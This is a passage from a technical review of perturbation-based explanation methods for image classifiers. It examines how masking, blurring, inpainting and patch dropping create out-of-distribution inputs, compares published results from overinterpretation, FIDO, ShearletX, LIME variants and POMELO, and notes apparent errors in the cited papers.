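The porcupine example shows how hard this separation is in practice. Its preserved region scored higher than the whole photograph, which could have happened for several reasons. Perhaps the original background contained something that lowered the porcupine score, and blurring removed it. Perhaps the classifier had learned from wildlife photographs that a sharp animal against a soft background is likely to be a porcupine. Or perhaps the partly blurred image was unfamiliar to the classifier and produced an inflated score. Only the first two explanations describe how the classifier treats real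 photographs, and we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

In the deletion search on the same photograph, blurring the best 20% of the image lowered the score about as much as blurring all of it. A region that is nearly sufficient when kept, and that lowers the score this much when blurred, is more likely to contain the main evidence than a region that passes only one of these tests. But both tests use blur, so an error caused by blur could affect both.

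A more direct remedy is to estimate how natural each altered image is. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) does this for methods that average over many random masks. It gives each altered image an inlier score, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the same source as the original data. If an image has a high class probability but a low inlier score, the method reduces its influence on the map. Extremal perturbations have no equivalent term, and adding one would require a score that stays reliable even when the mask is optimized to exploit its errors.

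### Overinterpretation

If smoothness is what keeps the search from exploiting odd images, a search without it should find sufficient sets of pixels that look meaningless. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found many. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels S such that

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the photograph with every pixel outside S set to the average colour of the training images, f_c is the probability of class c, and τ is a chosen confidence, such as 0.99.

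To find such a set, they start from the whole image, remove the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least, and repeat until no pixels are left. They then put pixels back in reverse order until the probability reaches τ. This would take about four billion runs of the classifier for a photograph with 89,401 pixels, so for ImageNet they remove 100 pixels at a time and use gradients to choose them.

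Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. From each image, they kept only the 5% of pixels that would be removed last, about 51 pixels. A ResNet18 network that classified 95.2% of the complete images correctly still classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly, and its average confidence rose by 0.016. When the 5% was chosen at random, accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Four people shown 100 of the images with selected pixels identified 19.2% of them, and 68.2% when half of each image was visible.

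On ImageNet, the Inception v3 classifier needed an average of 9.14% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. The selected pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they lay in the sky. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

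These figures show how much the claim that no smaller mask suffices depends on requiring the mask to be smooth, since a very small part of an image can be enough when scattered pixels are allowed. They do not directly contradict the claim, because the networks, the fill and the target all differ from those of Fong and colleagues.

### What the sparse pixels mean

Carter and colleagues argue that overinterpretation differs from an adversarial example because the remaining pixels are unaltered. They think these sparse pixels contain statistical patterns that are really present in the dataset. To test this, they trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image's pixels. These networks classified new images, reduced in the same way, almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify complete images (ResNet18 reached 95.0%, compared with 51.3% when the pixels were chosen at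 random).

Another possible explanation is that the selection itself carries information. The remaining pixels are the ones that best supported the original network's prediction, so another network could learn to infer that prediction from their arrangement. A supplementary result supports this. ResNet20, a smaller network, classified 92.5% of complete images correctly, but it reached 94.9% when Carter and colleagues trained and tested it on remnants selected using ResNet18. ResNet20 is unlikely to have extracted more evidence from a twentieth of an image than from all of it. A simpler explanation is that it learned to infer ResNet18's predictions.

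The ImageNet results raise a similar doubt. New Inception v3 networks reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on the selected 10% of pixels, compared with 64.5% when trained on a random 10%. When the correct class only had to be among the top five predictions, the random pixels gave slightly higher accuracy, 85.4% compared with 83.7%. A random tenth of a photograph evidently contains much information about its class, so high accuracy after retraining does not require a strange pattern in the selected pixels.

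In the same experiment, the ordinary Inception v3, which had not been trained on such images, was only 0.75% accurate on the random tenth of pixels. The retrained networks could use the information in these pixels but the ordinary network could not, so images made of scattered pixels on a flat background are far from its training data. The search for sufficient subsets looks among such images for the rare ones that the classifier labels confidently and correctly. Some of these may show which patterns the classifier uses in real photographs, and others may work only because the rest of the image is blank.

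The subsets also depend heavily on the individual classifier. When a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, was given only the pixels that the first had selected, it classified 25.8% of the images correctly. The subsets depend on the search method too. On ImageNet, the selected pixels were concentrated along the borders of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds. But on CIFAR-10, the same gradient-based search also favoured the borders, while a slower search on the same ResNet18 selected different pixels. Both sets are sufficient, as they point out, so the location of a sufficient subset cannot by itself show which pixels the classifier normally relies on.

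Carter and colleagues raise a serious objection to methods such as extremal perturbations, which permit only smooth regions. If a classifier relies on scattered, meaningless pixels, an accurate explanation should show them, but these methods will show something more reassuring. Fong and colleagues exclude scattered masks because they expect them to exploit quirks of the network, while Carter and colleagues keep them because those quirks may be how the network works. With a fixed fill, it is difficult to say who is right about a given image, because both kinds of mask are tested on altered images.

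Sufficiency therefore always depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes this condition in its definition, claiming only that the pixels it keeps are sufficient "within the optimization composite". That composite combines the kept pixels with a blurred background and distractor content that deliberately changes the picture. Holding the output steady against misleading surroundings is a harder test than holding it steady against grey, but the result still applies only to composites of this kind.

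### Small changes that stay small inside the network

Elliott and colleagues avoid the fill altogether. They keep the whole photograph and search for the smallest change to its colours that gives it a different label. An unrestricted search of this kind produces an adversarial example, with faint changes spread over the entire image. They attribute part of the problem to the depth of the network, since each layer can amplify a tiny change in the one before. They therefore penalise changes in the inner layers as well, and minimise

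(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σₗ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative value means the label has changed. The target T is −2. C⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l, and the middle term, a perceptual loss, adds up the changes in the chosen layers. The last term limits the change to the pixels. The map, which is usually blurred, shows how much each pixel changed.

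With the perceptual loss, the changes concentrate on the object instead of spreading across the background. The best version, which also multiplies the map by a gradient, had a localisation error of 0.41 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.52 for extremal perturbations. The error was 0.43 without the gradient and 0.46 without either the gradient or the perceptual loss, so the perceptual loss accounts for a modest part of the improvement. Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 images, which appear to be half of the test set.

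They measured deletion and insertion on 5,000 photographs. Insertion reverses deletion, starting from a blurred copy and restoring the most important pixels first. Its score is the area under the probability curve, so higher is better.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Perceptual loss, no blurring | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Perceptual loss, blur width 5.0 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

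The new method's unblurred map does far better than extremal perturbations on deletion but worse on insertion. With enough blurring, the new method is ahead on both, though by only 0.01 on insertion. The comparison may be unfair to extremal perturbations. Elliott and colleagues used the default settings of the TorchRay library, which produce a single mask covering 10% of the image. Such a mask barely ranks the pixels inside it, and both metrics depend on ranking. In the pointing game on VOC, where extremal perturbations combine several areas, they beat the new method by 88.0% to 85.1%. On the enlarged photographs, the new method led by 88.2% to 86.4%.

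The altered images look the same as the originals to a person, with no blurred patches or grey holes. This doesn't make them in-distribution, because adversarial examples look normal too. The perceptual loss adds a stricter condition, but it measures closeness with the inner layers of a neural network, not with an independent model of photographs. Elliott and colleagues presented it as a lightweight substitute for such a model, which they considered out of reach for ImageNet. The method finds the pixels changed by the smallest edit that alters the label, and those need not be the pixels that would be sufficient on their own.

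### Artificial edges and ShearletX

Smooth masks can't isolate fine detail, so one that keeps the strings of a harp also keeps the child playing it. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek and colleagues propose ShearletX, a method that can keep the strings without the child. It first represents the photograph as a sum of shearlets, which are short, elongated ripples with different sizes, positions and directions. Each shearlet has a coefficient that measures how strongly it is present. ShearletX then masks these coefficients instead of the pixels, so it can keep a string and remove the smooth surface behind it.

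The search rewards a high class probability and penalises both the number of shearlets that remain and the total brightness of the resulting image, but it has no smoothness condition. To show that this doesn't lead to artifacts, Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlets cannot create a new edge in an idealised image of unlimited resolution. As the shearlets get smaller, their coefficients stay relatively large at an edge but shrink very quickly in a smooth area. The mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't make the coefficients in a smooth area shrink slowly enough to form an edge.

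Real photographs have limited resolution, so they also measured artificial edges directly with a hallucination score:

HS = (edge pixels in the explanation but not in the photograph) / (edge pixels in the photograph)

If a photograph has 10,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 500, the score is 0.05. On 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier, extremal masks covering 20% of the image scored almost zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher, and pixel masks with no smoothness condition scored far higher than either. One of these pixel masks produced the outline of a barn that was not in the photograph.

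This is the clearest evidence that the smoothness limit in extremal perturbations works as intended, since the limit almost eliminates one specific kind of artifact. We can infer little from this about whether the image is realistic overall, because a completely grey image also has no new edges and would score zero.

Kolek and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the share of the class probability an explanation keeps by the share of the image's information it keeps. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. ShearletX scored higher than extremal masks on all three of their information measures. It is slower, taking 54 seconds per image compared with 12 seconds for an extremal mask of one fixed area on a small classifier.

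The guarantee about edges covers the finished explanation, which leaves out the removed shearlets. But during the search, the method replaces the removed coefficients with random noise of a similar size before passing the image to the classifier, and this noise can add edges and textures. Kolek and colleagues accept that these images are off-distribution. They avoid using an inpainter because it might restore the parts that the classifier relies on.

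## Filling the removed region with a generative model

Other researchers, unlike Kolek and colleagues, accept that an inpainter may restore removed evidence because the images it produces look like photographs. The Gaussian model and PatchSampler predict a small patch from the pixels just around it. An inpainter uses all the visible pixels and can fill large holes of any shape, so it can replace a whole car with road and hedge.

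### FIDO

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) searched for a mask, using an inpainter to fill in the pixels that each random mask dropped. They call the method FIDO, for "fill in the dropout" region. Their strongest inpainter was DeepFill-v1, a neural network that continues the surrounding texture into the removed region.

An inpainter has to know exactly which pixels are missing. Fong and Vedaldi's masks contain values such as 0.5, which blend the original with the fill and leave no definite hole. FIDO therefore uses only masks of zeros and ones. What it adjusts is θ, a grid of probabilities, one for keeping each pixel. A preservation search runs as follows:

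1. Set every keep-probability to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks. Each pixel u gets a 1 with probability θᵤ and a 0 otherwise.
3. For each mask, give the inpainter the kept pixels and let it fill in the rest.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute the log-odds of the chosen class.
5. Adjust the probabilities so that the class scores higher and fewer pixels stay, then return to step 2. Stop after 300 batches.

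The quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = E[−s_c(x′) + λ‖m‖₁]

Here s_c is the log-odds of class c, ‖m‖₁ is the number of kept pixels, and E is the average over masks and fills. For deletion, the search minimises E[s_c(x′) + λ‖1 − m‖₁]. The paper prints the two size penalties the other way round. This looks like a mistake, because under the paper's definition of the mask, removing the whole photograph would minimise the printed deletion objective.

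Step 5 needs a gradient, and a coin toss doesn't have one, because a tiny change in θᵤ usually leaves the result of the toss as it was. FIDO gets round this with the Concrete distribution, a smooth stand-in for the toss:

mᵤ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[logit θᵤ + logit r] / T)), where logit p = log(p/(1 − p))

The number r is random, between 0 and 1, and the temperature T is 0.1. With r = 0.4, the result is 0.988 for θᵤ = 0.7 and 0.981 for θᵤ = 0.69. The value stays close to 0 or 1, but it now changes with θᵤ.

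The finished grid of probabilities is the attribution map. Computing it for one photograph takes about a minute on a graphics processor. Chang and colleagues still needed some of the older safeguards, namely a coarse 56 by 56 grid and a mild total-variation penalty, because a finer grid left small artifacts outside the object even with the inpainter.

"Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation" also tests a simpler method, which thresholds Fong and Vedaldi's continuous mask to choose the region that the inpainter fills. On 1,000 photographs, this method's localisation error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2% depending on the threshold, while FIDO's was 52.1%.

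### Compact maps that miss the box

The main test ran the preservation search with a ResNet classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It measured localisation error and the saliency metric, and lower is better for both. The saliency metric, which is the logarithmic score from the knockoff study, is lower when the box is small and the classifier still recognises the enlarged crop.

| Fill used by FIDO, or fixed box | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
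|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of visible pixels nearby | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| DeepFill-v1 | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Whole image as the box | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Central box, half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |

DeepFill-v1 has by far the best saliency metric. Without the logarithm, the box's share of the image is typically about 0.98 times the class probability with DeepFill-v1 and 2.15 times with blur. But the same maps are the worst of the six at locating the object, and only 2.7 points better than a box around the entire image.

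Chang and colleagues explain that FIDO marks only the few pixels that sustain the prediction, including pixels of context, so they don't expect it to match the large boxes that people draw. In a photograph of a tench, a fish, the map highlighted part of the net around it. On 1,971 photographs, maps made with DeepFill-v1 had the smallest share of highlighted pixels outside the object's box, which suggests that many of the maps' boxes fail because they are too small.

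The choice of threshold may also have raised FIDO's error. The researchers always drew FIDO's boxes around the pixels with a probability above 0.5, but they tuned the threshold for three of the competing methods. Agarwal and Nguyen later tuned it for FIDO too. On 2,000 correctly classified photographs, they measured an error of 27.9% for FIDO and 39.7% for the whole-image box. These errors are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the photographs differ, but FIDO's lead over the whole-image box grew from 2.7 points to 11.8.

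The saliency metric uses a crop of the original photograph, so FIDO's good score can't come from inpainted content. The score shows that a small box around the highlighted pixels holds much of what the classifier needs, but the highlighted pixels alone may hold less, because the crop also includes every unmarked pixel inside the box.

Chang and colleagues also tested the maps on 1,533 photographs by replacing pixels with DeepFill-v1's output, most important first. The maps made with DeepFill-v1 needed the fewest replacements to lower the class score. The researchers acknowledge that using the same inpainter for both the maps and the test favours those maps, but the maps made with the other two context-dependent fills also beat those made with blur, noise and mean colour.

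### An inpainter inside three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen put the inpainter DeepFill-v1 into three existing methods. In the sliding-patch method, a 29-by-29-pixel square moves across the photograph in steps of three pixels, and DeepFill-v1 fills the square at each of 4,356 positions. In LIME, it fills the randomly removed superpixels. Both methods are otherwise unchanged.

Adding an inpainter to Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation didn't improve the maps in preliminary trials, so Agarwal and Nguyen first rewrote its search. Their version, MP2, starts with nothing removed. At each step it removes the two cells of the 28 by 28 mask to which the score is most sensitive, and it stops when the class probability falls to chance, 0.001 for ImageNet. It has no size penalty, smoothness penalty, random shifts or fixed number of steps. Its mask is binary, so an inpainter can replace the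 blur.

They compared each method with its inpainting version on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion metric, usual fill | Deletion metric, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

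Inpainting helps in every row, but the gains in localisation are modest. For MP2 the improvement is 0.37 points, or about seven photographs out of 2,000. Rewriting the search while keeping blur had already reduced the error by 4.95 points from the original meaningful perturbation's 29.35%, more than thirteen times the gain from inpainting. The paper gives the error of the whole-image box, which uses no map, as 39.7% in the table and 38.56% in the caption. The inpainted sliding patch falls between these figures, so it may be slightly better or slightly worse than using no map.

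The deletion metric improves more evenly. In Agarwal and Nguyen's table, LIME with inpainting scores better on it than MP2 with inpainting, at 0.1171 against 0.1311, although they write that MP2 with inpainting beat every other method. LIME with inpainting also scores better on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, at 0.1582 against 0.1871.

They also tested whether the maps stay the same when an arbitrary setting changes. For LIME, they repeated the explanation with five different batches of 500 random masks and measured the structural similarity of the maps, which is 1 for identical maps. Over 1,000 photographs, inpainting raised the similarity from 0.553 to 0.647 with 50 superpixels and from 0.163 to 0.371 with 150. The photograph of the kuvasz, the white dog that the classifier mistook for a "paper towel" in LIME's grey-filled samples, shows why. When the gaps were inpainted, the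 classifier usually still recognised the breed unless the dog's eye was missing, so LIME's linear model picked out the eye every time.

The other two methods gave mixed results. When the width of the sliding patch varied from 5 to 53 pixels, inpainting raised the structural similarity between maps from 0.698 to 0.781 but lowered their rank correlation from 0.404 to 0.317. When the mask size varied for MP2, structural similarity barely changed (0.476 to 0.479), while rank correlation rose from 0.522 to 0.698. Inpainting helped LIME most on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, but grey was often the more stable fill for birds and medium-sized objects. Some inpainted samples of these kept a high class probability whatever was missing, which gives the linear model as little information as samples that all score near zero.

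### Painting a background around a bird

FIDO's main results come from the preservation search, which Agarwal and Nguyen think is the wrong one to use with an inpainter. They took 50 photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation network, and used DeepFill-v1 to fill either the bird or everything except the bird. The inpainter replaced the birds with believable water, grass or sky, but when it filled everything else, it produced backgrounds containing feathers and beaks.

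The inpainter was trained to fill a hole by continuing what surrounds it. When a bird is cut out of an image, the inpainter replaces it with the surrounding background, but when everything except the bird is cut out, the inpainter has only the bird to extend into the missing region.

This could distort a preservation map. The search looks for a small region that keeps the classifier's score high, and a patch of plumage would score well if the inpainter filled in more plumage around it. The classifier would then be responding partly to the inpainted feathers, so the map would overstate how sufficient the patch is on its own.

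Chang and colleagues chose preservation because their deletion maps contained more artifacts, particularly with the mean-colour fill. They suspect that deletion is too easy, since the search can lower one class's score by raising any of the 999 others, which is also how adversarial examples work. Preservation requires raising the score of one particular class, which is harder. This can be true even though deletion makes the inpainter's task easier.

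MP2 with inpainting beats FIDO on localisation (24.03% against 27.9%) and on the deletion metric (0.1311 against 0.1638), and Agarwal and Nguyen take this as confirmation that deletion is the better objective. But MP2 with plain blur also beats FIDO on both, so much of the advantage must come from other differences between the searches. The scores are therefore inconclusive, and the pasted feathers are better evidence for the deletion objective.

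### LIME with a newer inpainter

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced DeepFill-v1, from 2018, with LaMa, a newer inpainter whose layers combine information from across the whole image. LIME needs about 1,000 filled images per explanation, so they wanted a fast inpainter, and LaMa is small (27 million parameters). They call the combination LILI.

Better inpainting models can restore the object that was meant to be removed, because LIME's segmentation often leaves thin strips of the object outside its superpixel. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips almost completely, and LaMa painted all three back from the remaining strips. LILI therefore enlarges each removed superpixel by a few pixels on every side. With the larger hole, LaMa painted background in place of the rose hips.

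Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, comparing 10,000 ImageNet photographs with five altered versions of each. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's default of filling each superpixel with its mean colour, and 56.5 for DeepFill, the older of the two inpainters. By this measure, DeepFill's images were less realistic than those filled with flat colour. This casts some doubt on the idea that DeepFill improves maps by keeping images realistic, although the study used a reimplementation of DeepFill.

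The measure also does not penalise an inpainter for restoring the removed object. The altered images come from the same photographs that serve as the reference, so an inpainter that restored every removed object perfectly would score close to zero. The rose hips that LaMa painted back would have improved its score.

The saliency metric was used to score the maps on 100 photographs with the Inception-v3 classifier. LIME averaged −1.625, and LILI averaged −1.816 at its best enlargement, three pixels. At the same class probability, LILI's score corresponds to a box about 17% smaller than LIME's. DeepFill's best score was −1.744, at eight pixels, where it beat LaMa's −1.692. The scores vary far more between photographs than between methods, and the paper reports no significance test, so LILI's lead is only suggestive. LILI clearly succeeded on one photograph of a sticking plaster, where it ranked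 the plaster as the most important superpixel and all eight rules for choosing a flat colour failed to do so.

Lindl and colleagues' stability results contradict those of Agarwal and Nguyen. They explained each of 100 photographs ten times and measured how well the rankings of the ten most important superpixels agreed, with 1 for complete agreement. Plain LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME with DeepFill 0.723. They suggest that inpainting adds variation because the content painted into a superpixel depends on which others are missing, whereas the mean colour is always the same. Agarwal and Nguyen also compared inpainting with grey rather than the mean colour, so inpainting may make LIME more stable only when compared with a fill as harsh as grey.

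An explanation took 4.4 seconds with plain LIME, about 9 with DeepFill and a little over 12 with LILI, on one graphics processor.

### POMELO

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) point out that random masks seldom remove all the parts of a large feature together. If hair covers ten segments, masking each with probability one half removes all ten in about one in a thousand samples. Their method, *POMELO*, instead changes the whole image slightly without masking any region, so that all the hair changes colour at once.

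POMELO makes variations of the photograph with one of two generative models. The first is a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers and can recover the image exactly from the list. POMELO moves the photograph's list part of the way towards a random one and converts the result into an image. The second is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. POMELO adds noise to the photograph in a way the model could reverse exactly, then introduces some randomness while reversing it to produce a variation.

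Since no segment is simply present or absent, LIME's list of ones and zeros no longer works. POMELO records how much of each segment i survives:

rᵢ = 1 − (change in segment i) / (largest possible change in segment i)

A pixel of brightness 0.8 can change by at most 0.8, by turning black. If its brightness falls to 0.4, r is 0.5. LIME's linear model then predicts the class probability from these values.

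The experiments used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, at 64 by 64 pixels, with a classifier that predicts hair colour. To check how natural the altered portraits were, Ademi and colleagues computed each one's Mahalanobis distance from the training images in a network's internal features. A larger distance means a less typical image. They used CIFAR-10 images, most of which are not faces, as a reference.

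| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Diffusion inpainting of segments | 418 |
| Mean colour of each segment | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 640 |
| Black | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, portraits with blacked-out segments resemble the training data less than pictures of lorries and frogs do. The classifier also tends to label these portraits "black hair", which biases the answer. However, filling each segment with its mean colour works almost as well as using the generative models. Each segment covers only about 60 to 120 pixels in these small images, so averaging its colour changes the image little.

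The maps from the normalizing flow overlapped best with regions that people had marked, but Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show what the classifier relied on. They also tested how well each map predicts the classifier's response to deleted pixels, but they hesitate to draw conclusions because each kind of map did best when the test used the same fill that was used to make it. In repeated runs, LIME with blur or the mean colour gave much more stable maps than POMELO.

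Making 1,000 samples took about 2 seconds with ordinary fills, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has twelve times as many pixels as these portraits. The generative model also needs the classifier's training images, or similar ones, which LIME doesn't need.

Ademi and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of changing the whole image. If every blond celebrity in the collection had blue eyes, the generative model would change hair and eyes together, and the map would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. They consider this useful for finding accidental correlations in a dataset. But because the map reflects both the classifier and the dataset, a reader can't tell from it whether the classifier uses the eyes or whether they are highlighted only because they correlate with the hair.

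### Removing seals from drone photographs

Large text-guided diffusion models produce the most convincing fills so far. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one of them, Stable Diffusion, to examine a program that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska (*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*). They outlined the detected seals in 44 photographs and had the model fill the outlines with natural background. The program then found no seals in 36 of the 44.

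In the other eight photographs, it still found at least one. The paper gives the mean confidence of these remaining detections as 0.108, which can't be right, because the program ignores detections below 0.40. The figure is consistent with an average over all 44 photographs that counts the 36 successes as zero. The eight would then average about 0.59, compared with 0.696 before the edit.

The researchers conclude that the program relies on the seals' shape and not on the background. The edit supports the claim about the background but not the one about shape, because it removes the animals' colour and texture along with their outline. A companion experiment pasted the seals onto 15 artificial backgrounds, including offices and deserts, and the program missed them in only 6.4% of 660 images. This is further evidence that the program doesn't need the ice, although images of seals in offices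 are out of distribution.

Each removal took between 3.0 and 4.5 seconds, depending on how Aghakishiyeva and colleagues drew the outline. At that rate, the 1,000 samples for a single LIME explanation would take 50 to 75 minutes. They recommend the technique for investigating particular failures, not for routine use.

### How inpainters go wrong

The rose hips illustrate the most obvious failure, in which the inpainter restores what the mask removed. As *OmniPaint* (2025) notes, standard training hides part of an image and rewards the network for reproducing the original, so the network learns to put the object back. Enlarging the hole helps when a visible strip of the object revealed what was missing, but not when the rest of the scene reveals it, as a wheel arch does for a wheel.

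An inpainter can also add an object that was never there. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to three causes. Training often pairs a hidden object with a caption for the whole image, which teaches the model to add objects that the prompt doesn't mention. Leftover cues, such as a shadow or the shape of the hole, can lead the model to generate an object that matches them. The model may also rely more on what images generally contain than on the visible scene. The problem is worse with large holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) limits fills to half the image because, beyond that, Stable Diffusion often produces the requested class by adding another object. In an attribution map, the change in score would then reflect the new object as well as the loss of the old one.

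Wang and colleagues suppress unwanted objects by steering the fill towards a second network's blurry estimate of the average of all plausible fills. In effect, they multiply the probability of each fill by exp(−λd²), where d is its distance from that average. This suits photo editing but can distort how probable each fill is given the visible pixels. Suppose a hole in a picture of a flock of geese would contain another goose 30% of the time and grass 70% of the time. If the grass is close to the average and λd² is 2 for the goose, the goose's share drops to about 5%. The classifier's average score over these fills then no longer estimates what it would output from the visible pixels.

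A single fill can mislead in the same way. If the classifier gives "goose" a probability of 0.9 with the second bird and 0.1 with grass, the correct average is 0.34, and no single fill comes near it. DeepFill-v1 returns one result for each hole, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues fixed the random seed, so they too saw one fill per edit. This affects LIME less, because each superpixel is missing from hundreds of samples with different neighbours. Results can depend heavily on which fill is drawn. When the researchers in the seal study asked for boats in place of seals, two very similar edits gave opposite results. The program detected nothing in one and reported a seal with a confidence of 0.45 in the other.

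Those edits also show the limits of what the model can generate. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the program misidentified half of those boats as seals. Cohen and colleagues left out some of ImageNet's fine-grained classes because Stable Diffusion couldn't depict them. LaMa was trained on scenes and faces, yet LILI uses it to fill holes in photographs of subjects as varied as birds and sticking plasters. When the inpainter fills a region poorly, the map may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

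Even a well-chosen fill can leave a faint seam along the edge of the mask. Stable Diffusion and similar models work on a compressed version of the image, and Wang and colleagues found that converting it back shifts brightness and colour slightly. Nobody notices this when the model generates an entire image, because the shift is the same everywhere, but when it fills a hole, the original pixels next to the fill keep their true colours.

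## Adapting the classifier to images with missing parts

The other remedy that Bhalla and colleagues describe is to leave the gap in the photograph and adapt the classifier. Researchers have done this by deleting the missing patches from the network's input, training on masked images, training a second network to stand in for the original, or correcting the original's confidence.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

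A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it needs a value at every pixel, whereas a vision transformer can run on only part of an image. The transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Later layers relate the tokens to one another through self-attention, which accepts any number of tokens. To remove part of the photograph, one deletes its tokens and runs the network on the rest, without filling in the missing pixels. The remaining tokens still encode their original positions.

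In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of removing patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They dropped the patches' tokens for ViT-S, a small transformer, and painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. They use "missingness bias" to mean errors caused by whatever fills the removed area rather than by the loss of what was there.

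With half of each photograph blacked out, many of the ResNet's labels fell into a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's labels stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. The ResNet also changed its label quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so the loss of the object can't be the main cause. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones. When the transformer changed its label, the new one was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

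Part of this advantage comes from the transformer itself, since ViT-S was much less biased than the ResNet even when both received black patches. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Blur also reduced the ResNet's bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs that they had blurred completely.

They then ran LIME on each photograph with eight fill colours and compared the patches that the resulting maps ranked highest. For the ResNet, maps made with different colours agreed little more than random maps did. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour, so this agreement is not evidence that the maps are right.

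A second test removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many photographs kept their label. It compared rankings from the network's own LIME map, a map from the same architecture trained from a different random start, a map from the other architecture, and a random ordering. On the transformer, removing patches ranked by its own map changed labels fastest, the map from the second transformer came next, and the other two rankings had little effect. On the ResNet, all four did about equally well. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the bias in the test, since blacking out almost any patches changes the ResNet's label. A test with black patches therefore can't show whether the ResNet's LIME maps were better than random.

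Dropping patches does not suit every method, because a token is either present or absent. Jain and colleagues therefore could not use their transformer with Fong and Vedaldi's search, which requires intermediate mask values, as does the search for extremal perturbations. Dropping patches is also coarse, since Jain and colleagues drop a whole patch if a mask touches any part of it.

### Whether the transformer needs further training

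Jain and colleagues conclude that a ViT-S doesn't need to be adapted to missing patches. They trained another ViT-S with half the patches missing from each image, and removing patches changed its predicted labels about as often as it changed those of the ordinary ViT-S.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, got a less favourable result. They gave the removed tokens zero weight in every self-attention layer, which is equivalent to deleting them. They measured how far all the class probabilities moved from those for the intact image, using ten ImageNet classes, X-rays and photographs of pets. Most methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. As more patches were removed, the probabilities moved further and further for networks without extra training, and moved least for those fine-tuned on incomplete images.

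The two findings are compatible because a label can stay the same while its probability changes. If the probability of "car" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, Jain and colleagues' test records no change, but a method that compares probabilities records a large one. LIME removes about half of the pieces in a typical sample, well beyond the range in which the untuned networks were reliable. Dropping patches avoids the false colours and edges that a fill can introduce, but an ordinary transformer receives all 196 tokens for every training image, so it still has to extrapolate when given only 98.

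### Training on masked images

If incomplete images are unfamiliar to a classifier, one can add them to its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, did this for text classifiers. They doubled each training batch by adding a masked copy of every text, with the same label. Each copy kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. When the remaining words don't determine the label, similar fragments appear with different labels, and the network minimises its training loss by giving each label a probability close to its frequency among those fragments.

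Across six datasets, the new networks were on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on complete texts. On the dataset where Hase and colleagues tested robustness, the new networks were up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

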